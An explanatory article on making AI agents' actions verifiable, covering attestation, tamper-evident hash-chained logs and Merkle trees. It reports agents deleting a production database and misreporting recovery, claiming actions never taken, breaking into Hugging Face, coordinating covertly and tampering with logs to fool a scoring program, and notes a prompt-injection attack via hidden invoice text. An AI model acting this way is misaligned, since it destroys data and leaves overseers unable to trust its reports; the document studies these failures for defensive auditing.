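# Verifiable evidence of what an AI agent did: attestation, tamper-evident logs and remote checking

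## What a remote party wants to know about an agent's action

Verifiable evidence of an AI agent's actions lets an outside party check what the agent did without having to trust the operator, the party that runs it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, for example by editing a file or paying a bill. An agent typically leaves an action record, a structured entry of what the agent did, who authorised the action and what resulted. But the software being checked usually writes this record itself, and the operator usually controls the machine as well. Two older computer security techniques, both developed for servers, laptops and network equipment, can help. Tamper-evident logs make later edits visible, and remote attestation gives a distant party a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine has loaded.

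In one example, an agent on a company laptop pays a supplier's invoice of 4,200 euros through a bank's API. It reads the invoice from a PDF, sends a payment order to the bank at 14:00 and writes an action record with the amount, the supplier's name and the manager who approved the payment. A week later, an auditor who has a phone but no access to the laptop has to find out what happened. The company is the operator, and the laptop and phone are both terminals, meaning devices that produce or check evidence.

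The auditor's questions come down to six, and they apply to any other action an agent might take:

1. Who signed the record? The agent's software, a security chip in the laptop and the bank all hold different keys, and a signature from the bank is worth more to the auditor than one from the agent.
2. When? Somebody may have written the record at 14:00 on the day of the payment, or on the night before the audit.
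3. Under which code did the agent run? The company may have approved a version with a spending limit of 5,000 euros and then run another.
4. Which operation did the laptop perform? The record may name the supplier while the payment order carried somebody else's account number.
5. With what effect? A correct order can fail at the bank, or go through twice.
6. Is anything missing? An accurate record of one payment is compatible with a second payment that nobody recorded. The property that no action is missing is completeness.

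Signatures and attestation mainly help a remote party verify who signed a record, when they signed it, and what code was running. It is harder to verify what the agent did, what effect it had, and whether anything is missing from the record, because of how these basic tools work.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the input gives a very different one. Changing 4,200 to 4,300 in the invoice record, for example, flips about half of the 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, or to find two inputs with the same hash. The best general method for finding two such inputs would take about 2^128 attempts. An auditor who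 has the hash from a reliable source can therefore accept the record from anybody, compute its hash and check that the two match.

Comparing hashes is only useful if the original hash comes from a reliable source, because whoever alters the record can also compute a new hash for it. Digital signatures address this with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The signer's software computes s = Sign(private key, H(record)), where H is the hash function. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, record, s), which returns yes or no. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce an s that passes. Hashes and signatures also protect whole logs. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If a witness outside the operator's control keeps the latest hash, a checker can use it to detect later deletions.

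A valid signature on the invoice record shows that some program with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not which program. The approved agent could have signed the record, but so could a modified agent without the spending limit, or a script that a clerk ran by hand, and Verify returns yes in each case. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this point to an operator required by regulation to run a particular audited model. If the operator swaps the model or disables a safety filter on the machine, the action records stay well-formed and correctly signed, because the software that the operator changed produces every field in them. Moving the private key into a chip prevents the key from being copied, but the modified agent can still send records to the chip for signing.

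In practice, even the signer's identity can be unclear. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that programs present to a service to gain access). If five agents and two employees use one key at the bank, the bank cannot tell from its own records which of them made a request.

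### Measurements and the register rule

To find out which code used a key, the auditor needs a measurement, which is a hash of software or configuration taken before or while it runs. The agent can't be trusted to measure itself, because a modified agent could submit the hash of the original program file. Usually, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a separate component whose contents later software cannot rewrite. On many laptops this component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a dedicated chip or code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor.

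Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines how a TPM stores measurements. The group, an industry consortium, has revised the specification since, and Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists Version 185 of March 2026 as the latest. The TPM has a set of platform configuration registers, each the size of one hash. For the registers that cover start-up, software has no command for writing a value of its choice. It can only "extend" a register, and the TPM then computes

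new = H(old || measurement)

where || joins two strings end to end. Suppose the laptop puts all its start-up measurements into one register, which begins as a row of zeros, r₀. The processor first runs a small piece of fixed code, which hashes the firmware (m₁). The firmware hashes the boot loader (m₂), the boot loader hashes the operating system's kernel (m₃), and the kernel, if someone has configured it to do so, hashes the agent program (m₄):

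- r₁ = H(r₀ || m₁)
- r₂ = H(r₁ || m₂)
- r₃ = H(r₂ || m₃)
- r₄ = H(r₃ || m₄)

Suppose somebody at the company has installed an altered kernel that hides changes to the agent. The boot loader hashes this kernel before starting it, so the register moves to r₃′ = H(r₂ || m₃′) instead of r₃. Once running, the altered kernel controls the laptop and can send the TPM anything, including the hash of an unmodified agent. But to bring the register to the expected r₄, it would need a value x for which H(r₃′ || x) = r₄, and the hash function makes finding such a value infeasible. The same four measurements in a different order would also give a different r₄.

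One register can record any number of measurements, but nobody can read them back from it, so the software that takes the measurements also keeps an ordinary log of them. The checking party recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the register. If the two match, the log contains every measurement that went into the register, in order. The checking party can then compare each entry with a reference value, the known-good measurement for that component.

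This design has two limits. First, a TPM takes no measurements of its own, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture document for remote attestation. Another component has to send it measurements, so the trustworthiness of the register depends on the first code that runs. The Trusted Computing Group calls such a component a "root of trust" and defines it as one whose misbehaviour nobody can detect. Second, the group's design lets a machine enter any state, including an insecure one, provided that it reports the state accurately. The laptop with the altered kernel starts up normally and can pay the invoice, and only someone who checks the register will find out about the alteration.

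### Quotes and nonces

The auditor cannot read a register in a laptop at the other end of the country, and if the company emails the value of r₄, the auditor is back to taking the company's word. A quote solves this. It is a signed statement that the TPM itself issues, and it comes about in four steps:

1. The checking party sends the laptop a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM together with a list of the registers to report.
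3. The TPM hashes the contents of those registers, places the result and the nonce in a fixed structure, and signs the structure with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM unencrypted.
4. The checking party verifies the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the register values with its reference values.

Without the nonce, the company could save a quote from a day when the laptop ran approved software and send it whenever anyone asked. The tutorial *TPM2 Quote* lists the other contents of the structure: the name of the signing key, clock and restart counters, the TPM's firmware version, and a field for data that the caller supplies, which holds the nonce. The TPM does not interpret this field, so a designer can put other data there too, and output-binding includes the hash of an action's outcome.

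A modified agent might try to forge a quote from ordinary data and have the TPM sign it. The Trusted Computing Group prevents this with a four-byte header, FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal (the last three bytes spell TCG), which begins every structure the TPM generates from its own state. When software submits outside data for signing, the TPM first checks whether the data begins with this header. If it does, the TPM does not issue the ticket needed to sign the data with the attestation key.

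The company could have generated the attestation key in software instead of in a TPM. Certificates guard against this. The TPM's manufacturer certifies an endorsement key inside the chip, and the laptop's manufacturer can certify that this chip is in this model of machine and properly connected to the code that feeds it. A certificate authority can then encrypt a challenge to the endorsement key. Only the genuine chip can decrypt the challenge, and it does so only if it also holds the attestation key. After a correct response, the authority certifies the attestation key. The auditor's confidence in the quote then depends on the honesty and competence of the manufacturers and the certificate authority, which is still a gain because none of them had any interest in the invoice.

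A quote over the laptop's registers with a nonce from 14:00 gives the auditor reasonable evidence that, since its last start, a laptop with a genuine TPM had loaded this firmware, this kernel and this version of the agent. The TPM can also tie an ordinary signing key to the registers, so that the key works only while they hold specified values. A signature on the invoice record from such a key therefore gives some information about the machine, but only about what it had loaded. Neither the quote nor the key contains any information about the 4,200 euros.

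### Trusted execution environments and confidential virtual machines

A TPM's measurements cover a long list of software, and a flaw anywhere in the kernel may let an administrator change the agent in memory after its measurement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) shortens the list. It is an area that the processor protects, so the host's operating system can neither read nor alter its contents. The processor measures the code when it loads the area and can sign the measurement in a quote much like a TPM's, including a field for outside data. Sokolov identifies this field as report_data in Intel's SGX, one of the older TEE designs. A confidential virtual machine extends the same protection to a complete virtual computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can read only ciphertext.

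If the invoice agent ran in a TEE, an employee with administrator rights on the host could no longer remove the spending limit while the agent was running. That matters a good deal when the operator is under suspicion. But everything that enters or leaves the TEE still passes through the host. The company could give the agent a forged invoice, hold back the bank's reply, or start a second agent outside the TEE that pays from the same account, and the quote would still be valid.

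Devices differ in how well they can isolate the component that measures and signs. Confidential virtual machines are mostly found on servers, so an agent on a laptop would probably have to move to a data centre to use one. Birkholz and colleagues describe a range of protection, from an operating system that keeps processes apart, through trusted execution environments (TEEs), to special hardware that resists attackers who open the chip or disturb its power supply. They note that the only real isolation in a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, may be the sturdiness of its housing.

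### The roles in RFC 9334

Evaluating a quote requires certificates from several manufacturers, up-to-date reference values and a policy for unusual cases, which a phone doesn't normally have. *RFC 9334* therefore divides the work among roles. The last column of the table shows which party fills each role in the invoice example.

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The laptop, including its TPM and the code that feeds it |
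| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a signed attestation result | A checking service outside the company |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor with the phone, or the bank |
| Endorser | Guarantees that the attester can measure and sign properly | The makers of the TPM and the laptop |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies known-good measurements | The suppliers of the operating system and the agent software |

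The architecture also gives the verifier and the relying party an owner each, who sets the policies for its decisions. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold any combination of roles, but some combinations defeat the purpose for the auditor. If the company runs both the laptop and the verifier, the signed verdict on the phone is again the operator's own statement.

The laptop's evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the "passport" model, the laptop sends its evidence to the verifier, receives an attestation result, and presents that result to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the laptop sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. Both models suit a phone, which needs the verifier's public key in a protected store and a program that can read attestation results, but no software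 to interpret TPM quotes. With the passport model, the auditor could also examine a stored result while the laptop is switched off, if someone obtained that result at the time of the payment.

A manufacturer's endorsement normally covers every device of a certain make, so it can't show an auditor which of those devices produced a quote. *RFC 9334* gives the example of a company network that should admit the company's own laptops but not every healthy laptop from the same factory. In an audit, the company could let an untouched laptop answer the nonce while the modified one makes the payments, and the quote would pass unless the auditor also knew which attestation key belongs to which laptop.

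Birkholz and colleagues also give the example of a bank whose systems might refuse to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. Remote attestation is typically used this way, to check a machine before giving it access. *RFC 9683*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, likewise describes a workflow for checking the firmware and software installed on network devices. An auditor wants evidence about one past action that will still be convincing a week later, which these checks were not designed to provide.

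### Three ways to show freshness

Evidence about a machine goes out of date, and Birkholz and colleagues give three methods by which a verifier can limit its age.

With synchronised clocks, the attester signs the time along with the measurements, and the verifier checks that

(time of checking) − (time of signing) < T

where T is the greatest age it will accept plus an allowance for differences between the clocks. The verifier needs no prior contact with the laptop, but it has to trust the laptop's clock. In many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, under the host's control.

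Nonces remove the need for a common clock. The verifier measures the interval on its own clock, from sending the nonce to checking the quote. Say the laptop started at 08:00:00, the verifier sent a nonce at 14:00:00, the TPM signed at 14:00:01 and the verifier checked the quote at 14:00:02. The interval is two seconds, and with T at ten seconds the quote passes as fresh. The measurements inside it are six hours old. To limit their age, the verifier has to add the time that they spent waiting on the laptop:

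(checking − sending of nonce) + (signing − measuring) < T

In the example, the left side is 2 + 21,601 = 21,603 seconds, so the test fails. Each bracket uses only one clock, so the clocks still don't need to be synchronised, but the second bracket's value comes from the laptop, and the verifier needs a reason to trust it. A start-up measurement on a machine that has been running for hours cannot meet a ten-second limit like this one. A verifier that accepts such a measurement is assuming that nothing relevant has changed since it was taken.

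The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends the same identifier to all parties at intervals, the attester includes the latest one in its evidence, and the verifier accepts evidence whose identifier falls within a recent window. The verifier does not have to remember a separate nonce for each device, which helps with thousands of small devices. But the distributor becomes a target, and an attacker who delays identifiers on their way to a verifier can make the verifier accept old evidence as current, even if the attester has since been compromised. Protecting the messages against alteration or reordering does not prevent this.

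If an auditor sends a nonce a week after the payment, the resulting quote can only describe the laptop's state at that later time. For evidence from 14:00, another party, perhaps the bank, must have sent a nonce at 14:00, or the laptop must have used a trustworthy clock or an epoch identifier. Somebody also has to keep the quote. Sokolov proposes that the action record refer to an attestation result from the time of the action, so that a later reviewer can examine the two together.

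### What a start-up measurement leaves out

The machine builds the chain of measurements from firmware to kernel once, when it resets. Some processors can begin a new chain without a restart, and Linux can keep hashing files as the system loads them. These features make the evidence more recent or more extensive, but they still measure software only as it loads. If an attacker exploits a bug in the running agent and alters its memory at 11:00, no file changes, nothing extends a register, and the quote at 14:00 still matches the reference values.

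The gap is wider for AI agents than for most programs because so little of their behaviour is determined by their code. The program that pays invoices may be a few thousand lines that pass text to a language model and carry out the tool calls it returns. The amount and the account number depend on the model, its system prompt and the invoice. A measurement of the program doesn't cover these three inputs unless someone has arranged to measure them too. Sokolov notes that measuring the model file is an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. If the model runs on a supplier's server, as it often does, the laptop's TPM has no access to it.

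Even a complete set of measurements would not determine which action the agent takes. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same model weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They say workload credentials, the short-lived certificates that data centres issue to a program after checking properties of its process, likewise identify the process without guaranteeing what it will do next. According to them, most identity-related vulnerabilities arise in the configuration of the individual agent, where somebody can inject a prompt, steal credentials or abuse the agent's access to tools without changing the underlying model. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. A line of white-on-white text in an invoice could direct the 4,200 euros to a different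 account, and the laptop's quote from that afternoon would show the same register values as after a correct payment.

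## Agents whose reports did not match what they did

Measurements show little about what the agent did with the invoice, so the auditor might read the agent's own account. That account can fail in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

A signature or a hash chain preserves what the agent wrote, even if it was false from the start. For example, an agent might record "supplier paid, 4,200 euros" although the bank rejected the order. To detect the error, the auditor needs evidence from the place where the effect should have occurred, in this case the bank account.

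An altered record was accurate until somebody changed it, for example by replacing 4,200 with 3,200. A checker can detect the edit by comparing the record's current hash with one that a witness stored before the change.

A record, such as one for a second payment to the same supplier, may be missing because somebody deleted it or because nobody ever wrote it. A witnessed hash chain reveals only deletions. To find a payment that was never logged, the auditor needs a full list from a party that handles every payment, which again means the bank.

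### False reports

One of the best-known false reports by an agent concerns a deleted database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and hosting software. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion.

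The agent's answer about recovery was also wrong. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he suspected the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quoted Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback includes database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

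Lemkin tested the answer directly by running the rollback, so he did not have to find out why it was wrong. But the same documentation lists the AI conversation context among the things a rollback reverses, so repairing the damage this way can also remove part of the record of how it happened. The public evidence for what the agent wrote comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts, and later accounts are not always reliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with AI-generated text, refers to "permanent data loss", which contradicts Lemkin's post about the rollback.

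Some false reports describe actions that never took place. In April 2025 the research non-profit Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed actions it could not have taken, such as running code when it had no tool for doing so. A list of the tools available to the model is enough to refute such a claim. If the model does have a code tool, a checker instead needs a record of the tool calls from the software that executed them.

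In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers looked for failures in agents that had persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run system commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as attackers, and documented eleven case studies. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task while the state of the system contradicted the report. The researchers could see this because they had access to both the system and the agent's messages. A remote auditor usually doesn't have access to both. The study was exploratory and its authors selected the cases as representative, so it shows that such reports occur in a realistic setting but not how often.

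METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, published a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. There is no total number of runs to compare the count with, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and an agent that covers its tracks well is harder to notice.

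Developers could try to train models to admit their mistakes. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 to do this, and *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives its results across five evaluations for hallucination, the production of false content as if it were fact:

| | Model confessed | Model did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Model did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

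The four figures add up to 95.3%, leaving 4.7% of answers unclassified. Among the classified answers, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations (39.2 out of 42.1), which is a good rate for a monitoring tool. But about 22% of its confessions (11 out of 50.2) were false, so an auditor would still need other evidence to check any single confession or denial. These evaluations also tested statements rather than actions, and a model won't confess to something it has no indication was wrong. For example, the invoice agent wouldn't confess to a problem with the 4,200 euros if the bank's rejection never reached it.

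### What remained of the Hugging Face intrusion

Checking a single report against the state of a database is fairly easy, but establishing what agents did over several days on several companies' machines is much harder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the solutions to the test.

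Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. This total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. The company's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentions "tens of thousands of automated actions" but describes a log of just over 17,000 events. It calls this the "full" action log, but the later timeline mentions retrieving only some of the agent's logs.

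Some accounts date the attack to 11–13 July, and the difference probably comes down to what they count. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Counting back two and a half days from the last recovered action gives the early hours of 11 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also fit this reading:

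| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The last three days account for 12,699 actions, or 72% of the total. The longer period would then include preparation on an outside machine, and the shorter one only the time inside Hugging Face. The replay page fits this explanation less well, because it lists "initial access" and a "foothold" under 9 July. It doesn't specify whose systems these were in, so the explanation remains an inference.

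Even an accurate list of the agent's actions would not show what effects they had. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face added that every destructive call the agent made to the cloud service used a setting that made the service simulate the operation without performing it. A log of only these calls' names would make it look as if the agent had destroyed a great deal. To show what happened, the log would also need to include the setting and the service's response.

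### Who held the records

No single party had all the evidence:

| Record | Who held it | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' transcripts and their messages to one another | OpenAI | Three investigators worked with OpenAI's records on its premises for six days |
| Agent logs on an outside code sandbox | A customer of another hosting company; Hugging Face retrieved some of them | Hugging Face's published reconstruction |
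| Logs from Hugging Face's processing nodes and API | Hugging Face | The same reconstruction, without live credentials and internal host names |
| Files that the agent stored in two public repositories | Hugging Face, and anyone who copied them | The files themselves |
| Records at four other online services whose accounts the agents used | Those services | Very little, since OpenAI did not name them |

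Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists, but the public has no access to the logs needed to check the count of 17,613.

At first, neither company could identify the source of the attack from its own records. On 16 July Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had produced them. OpenAI ran the agents but had not connected them with the break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A signed identity in each request might have helped them discover this sooner, provided the agents could not omit it.

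The most extensive outside check took place at OpenAI, where two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody could have obtained these figures from Hugging Face's side.

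OpenAI set the limits of this check, including the period in scope, 7–13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The investigators' statement of scope, which Argentina's National Defence University reproduces in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, excludes earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation process. METR took no payment, and the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. But they examined records that OpenAI had kept and gave them access to, and six days on the premises would not necessarily have revealed anything missing from those records.

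According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators had too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the rogue agents' written reasoning, which it was supposed to help check.

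Hugging Face used a language model too, the open-weight GLM-5.2, to reconstruct events and decode most of the commands the agent had encrypted. It ran the model on its own machines, and the model had no part in the attack. This removes one conflict of interest, but outsiders still can't compare the model's output with the original logs.

Outsiders didn't need either company's permission to check the files in the two public repositories. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team describes how its monitoring tools found the repositories during the attack and listed 544 objects in them. The team retrieved 510 of these. The recorded uploads began just after 17:00 UTC on 11 July and ended about eight and a half hours later. The team's own systems recorded these times, so this part of the timeline doesn't depend on OpenAI's or Hugging Face's logs. It covers about 8% of the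 roughly 108 hours of the campaign, and only the activity that went through these two repositories. Hugging Face had also submitted the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription can still examine them.

### Altered records

Greenblatt reports that tampering with logs was one way the agents tried to make the evaluation's scoring program accept false solutions. Like the auditor with the phone, the scoring program had no direct access to the work it was checking, and a log doesn't help with that if the agent being checked can edit it. noze's summary of the METR investigation classes 7% of the transcripts examined as spoofed. This figure needs some caution because it comes from a secondary source, and "spoofed" could cover both genuine transcripts that were later altered and transcripts that were fake from the start. A hash stored when the transcript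 was created would reveal a later alteration, but it wouldn't reveal a fake one because the hash would still match.

The logs on the outside sandbox raise the same concern. The agent had administrator rights on that machine, so in principle it could have edited or deleted the logs that Hugging Face later retrieved. Hugging Face compared them with its own platform logs, so its reconstruction is more reliable for actions that left traces in both. To falsify the record of such an action, the agent would have had to make matching changes on two companies' machines. The comparison is weaker for Hugging Face's processing nodes, because the agent had gained access to those too. It doesn't help with commands that ran only on the sandbox, for which Hugging Face had no second log.

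Developers have since offered hash-chained logs for agents, such as halo-record, and supporters of the TRACE attestation standard cite this intrusion when promoting it. How much of a log an agent can alter undetected depends on when the latest hash leaves the machine. If an outside witness receives it every minute, an agent with administrator rights can rewrite at most about a minute of history without contradicting the witness's record. If nobody outside receives it until the investigation begins, the agent can rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain.

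### Missing records

Hugging Face's reassurances about what the agent didn't do are harder to test than its list of what the agent did. According to its timeline, the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Five matching log entries would confirm that the agent read those datasets, but to confirm that it read no others, an investigator would need to know that the logs recorded every access and that all the entries survived.

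Hugging Face found no bulk extraction of databases, and no database write from the nodes it examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls these "bounded findings", since the absence of an extraction from the reviewed logs doesn't show that no data left. A search of detailed logs from the right machines still makes a large undetected theft less likely, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the system the logs covered.

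The public repositories show how little an outsider can do about this. The threat-intelligence team had copies of particular files, so it could show that the agent had uploaded them. But the 510 objects the team recovered contain no information about storage it didn't find, and the team could not determine the purpose of one change in them to a container image (a packaged piece of software).

To rule out missing records, every action must have to pass through a recorder before it happens. For the invoice agent, the bank could be the recorder, as long as the agent can't pay from any other account. If the bank numbers the payments from 1 to 57 and the agent's log has entries for 56 of them, the auditor can find which payment is missing from the log without asking the agent. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion worked across OpenAI's systems, an outside sandbox, Hugging Face's clusters and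 several public services, and no shared counter numbered their actions across all of these.

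## Hash-chained logs kept by the operator: halo-record and the internet drafts

An operator can keep a hash-chained log of its agent's actions without special hardware, and free software for this exists. Any device that can compute SHA-256, including an auditor's phone, can check such a log. But the operator can alter the log and recompute the hashes, so a successful check means little unless someone outside the company kept a hash from an earlier date.

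### A log of three entries

Suppose the invoice agent's software writes one entry for each step of the payment:

| Entry | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 13:58 | Read the supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros |
| e₂ | 13:59 | Received the manager's approval |
| e₃ | 14:00 | Sent the payment order to the bank |

The software first puts each entry into a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it down. Most of these logs use the text format JSON, which allows the same content to be written in many ways. For example, `{"amount":4200,"currency":"EUR"}` and `{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 4200.00}` have the same meaning but different bytes, so their hashes differ. Software that follows RFC 8785, a published rule for canonical JSON, turns both into the first version by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and writing every number in one fixed way. Without such a rule, a JavaScript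 program and a Python program could get different hashes for an entry that nobody has altered.

The software then adds the previous entry's hash to each entry and hashes the result. With C for the canonical form:

- h₁ = H(C(e₁, previous = 000…0))
- h₂ = H(C(e₂, previous = h₁))
- h₃ = H(C(e₃, previous = h₂))

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a row of zeros in place of the previous hash. The latest hash, h₃, is the head of the chain. It depends on every byte of all three entries, so a checker who knows the correct head can verify the whole log by recomputing three hashes. The operator can sign the head, s = Sign(private key, h₃), so that one signature covers all three entries.

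The calculation resembles the one for a TPM register. The TPM keeps its latest value where later software can't rewrite it, but h₃ sits in an ordinary file beside the entries.

Haber and Stornetta described linked records of this kind in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). Clients sent hashes of their documents to a time-stamping service, and each certificate the service issued included data from the previous client's request. To backdate a document, the service would have had to change certificates that other clients already held. In the invoice log, the company holds every link itself.

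### Editing, cutting and re-sealing

Suppose a clerk changes 4,200 to 3,200 in e₁ but doesn't change the hashes. When the checker recomputes the first hash, it won't match h₁, which shows that somebody altered the entry.

The clerk could instead cut off e₃. The remaining two entries form a valid chain that ends in h₂, because neither refers to a later entry. A signature doesn't necessarily prevent this, because if the software signs each new head, the clerk can present the older signature over h₂, which is still genuine.

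The company can also delete an entry from the middle and re-seal the log. Say the manager had no authority to approve the payment, and the company wants to hide e₂. It deletes e₂, links e₃ directly to e₁, computes a new head H(C(e₃, previous = h₁)) and signs it with its own key. Every hash and the signature now pass verification. Recomputing the chain takes a laptop well under a second, even for thousands of entries.

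Now suppose that a witness received two values from the company at 14:01: the number of entries, 3, and the head, h₃.

| Change to the log | Check of the log alone | Check against the witness's values |
|---|---|---|
| Edit e₁, keep the old hashes | Fails | Fails |
| Edit e₁, recompute all hashes | Passes | Fails, the head differs |
| Cut off e₃ | Passes | Fails, one entry is missing |
| Delete e₂, recompute the chain | Passes | Fails, the count and the head differ |

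The witness doesn't need access to the invoice and can't learn the amount or the supplier from the count and the hash. The check also works after the log has grown. If the log has 60 entries a week later, the auditor recomputes the chain and compares the third hash with h₃.

An auditor who keeps an old copy of the log can do the same job. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe a commercial ledger whose signing keys never leave a key-management service. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and re-sign it, and that only somebody with an earlier export could show this had happened. They also warn that an export can omit records even when every record in it is valid. Their software therefore reports whether an export is complete, and must report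 "false" when it can't determine this. They admit that an earlier version got this wrong.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log to protect against a different opponent, an intruder who takes over the machine after it has logged some entries. The machine shares a first secret key with a trusted computer. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at 11:00 finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the earlier ones, so the trusted computer would detect changes to anything logged before 11:00. This would help against an agent that breaks into its own log, but much less against the operator, who could keep a copy of the first key and derive all the others.

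Neither a witness nor an erased key helps if an entry was false from the start or the agent never wrote it.

### Merkle trees

A witness that stores only a count and a head can't check whether a new head extends the old log. If the company rewrites e₂ and later submits 60 entries with a new head, the witness accepts the values, and the change stays hidden until somebody compares the full log with the older values. Showing the auditor a single payment from a chain is also inefficient, because recomputing the head requires data about all the other entries.

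A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing the entries in pairs. Suppose the bank's confirmation arrives at 14:02 and becomes e₄. The software hashes the four entries separately to get a, b, c and d, and then combines them:

- ab = H(a || b)
- cd = H(c || d)
- R₄ = H(ab || cd)

R₄ is the root, which replaces the chain's head. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the company sends the auditor e₃ and an inclusion proof consisting of the hashes d and ab. The phone computes c from e₃, then cd = H(c || d), then H(ab || cd), and compares the result with the root that a witness holds. It never receives the other three entries.

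An inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. The record of the Hugging Face intrusion has about 17,600 entries, which is less than 2¹⁵ = 32,768, so a proof for a log of that length needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a plain chain, the company might have to send a hash for each of the other entries, or about 563,000 bytes. If the log were ten times as long, the tree proof would need only three more hashes. Crosby and Wallach made the same comparison for 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), and got 3 kilobytes for their tree and 800 megabytes for a chain.

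A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with the older one. When the log had three entries, its root was R₃ = H(ab || c). To show the witness that e₄ was only added at the end, the company sends ab, c and d. The witness checks two equations:

- H(ab || c) = R₃
- H(ab || H(c || d)) = R₄

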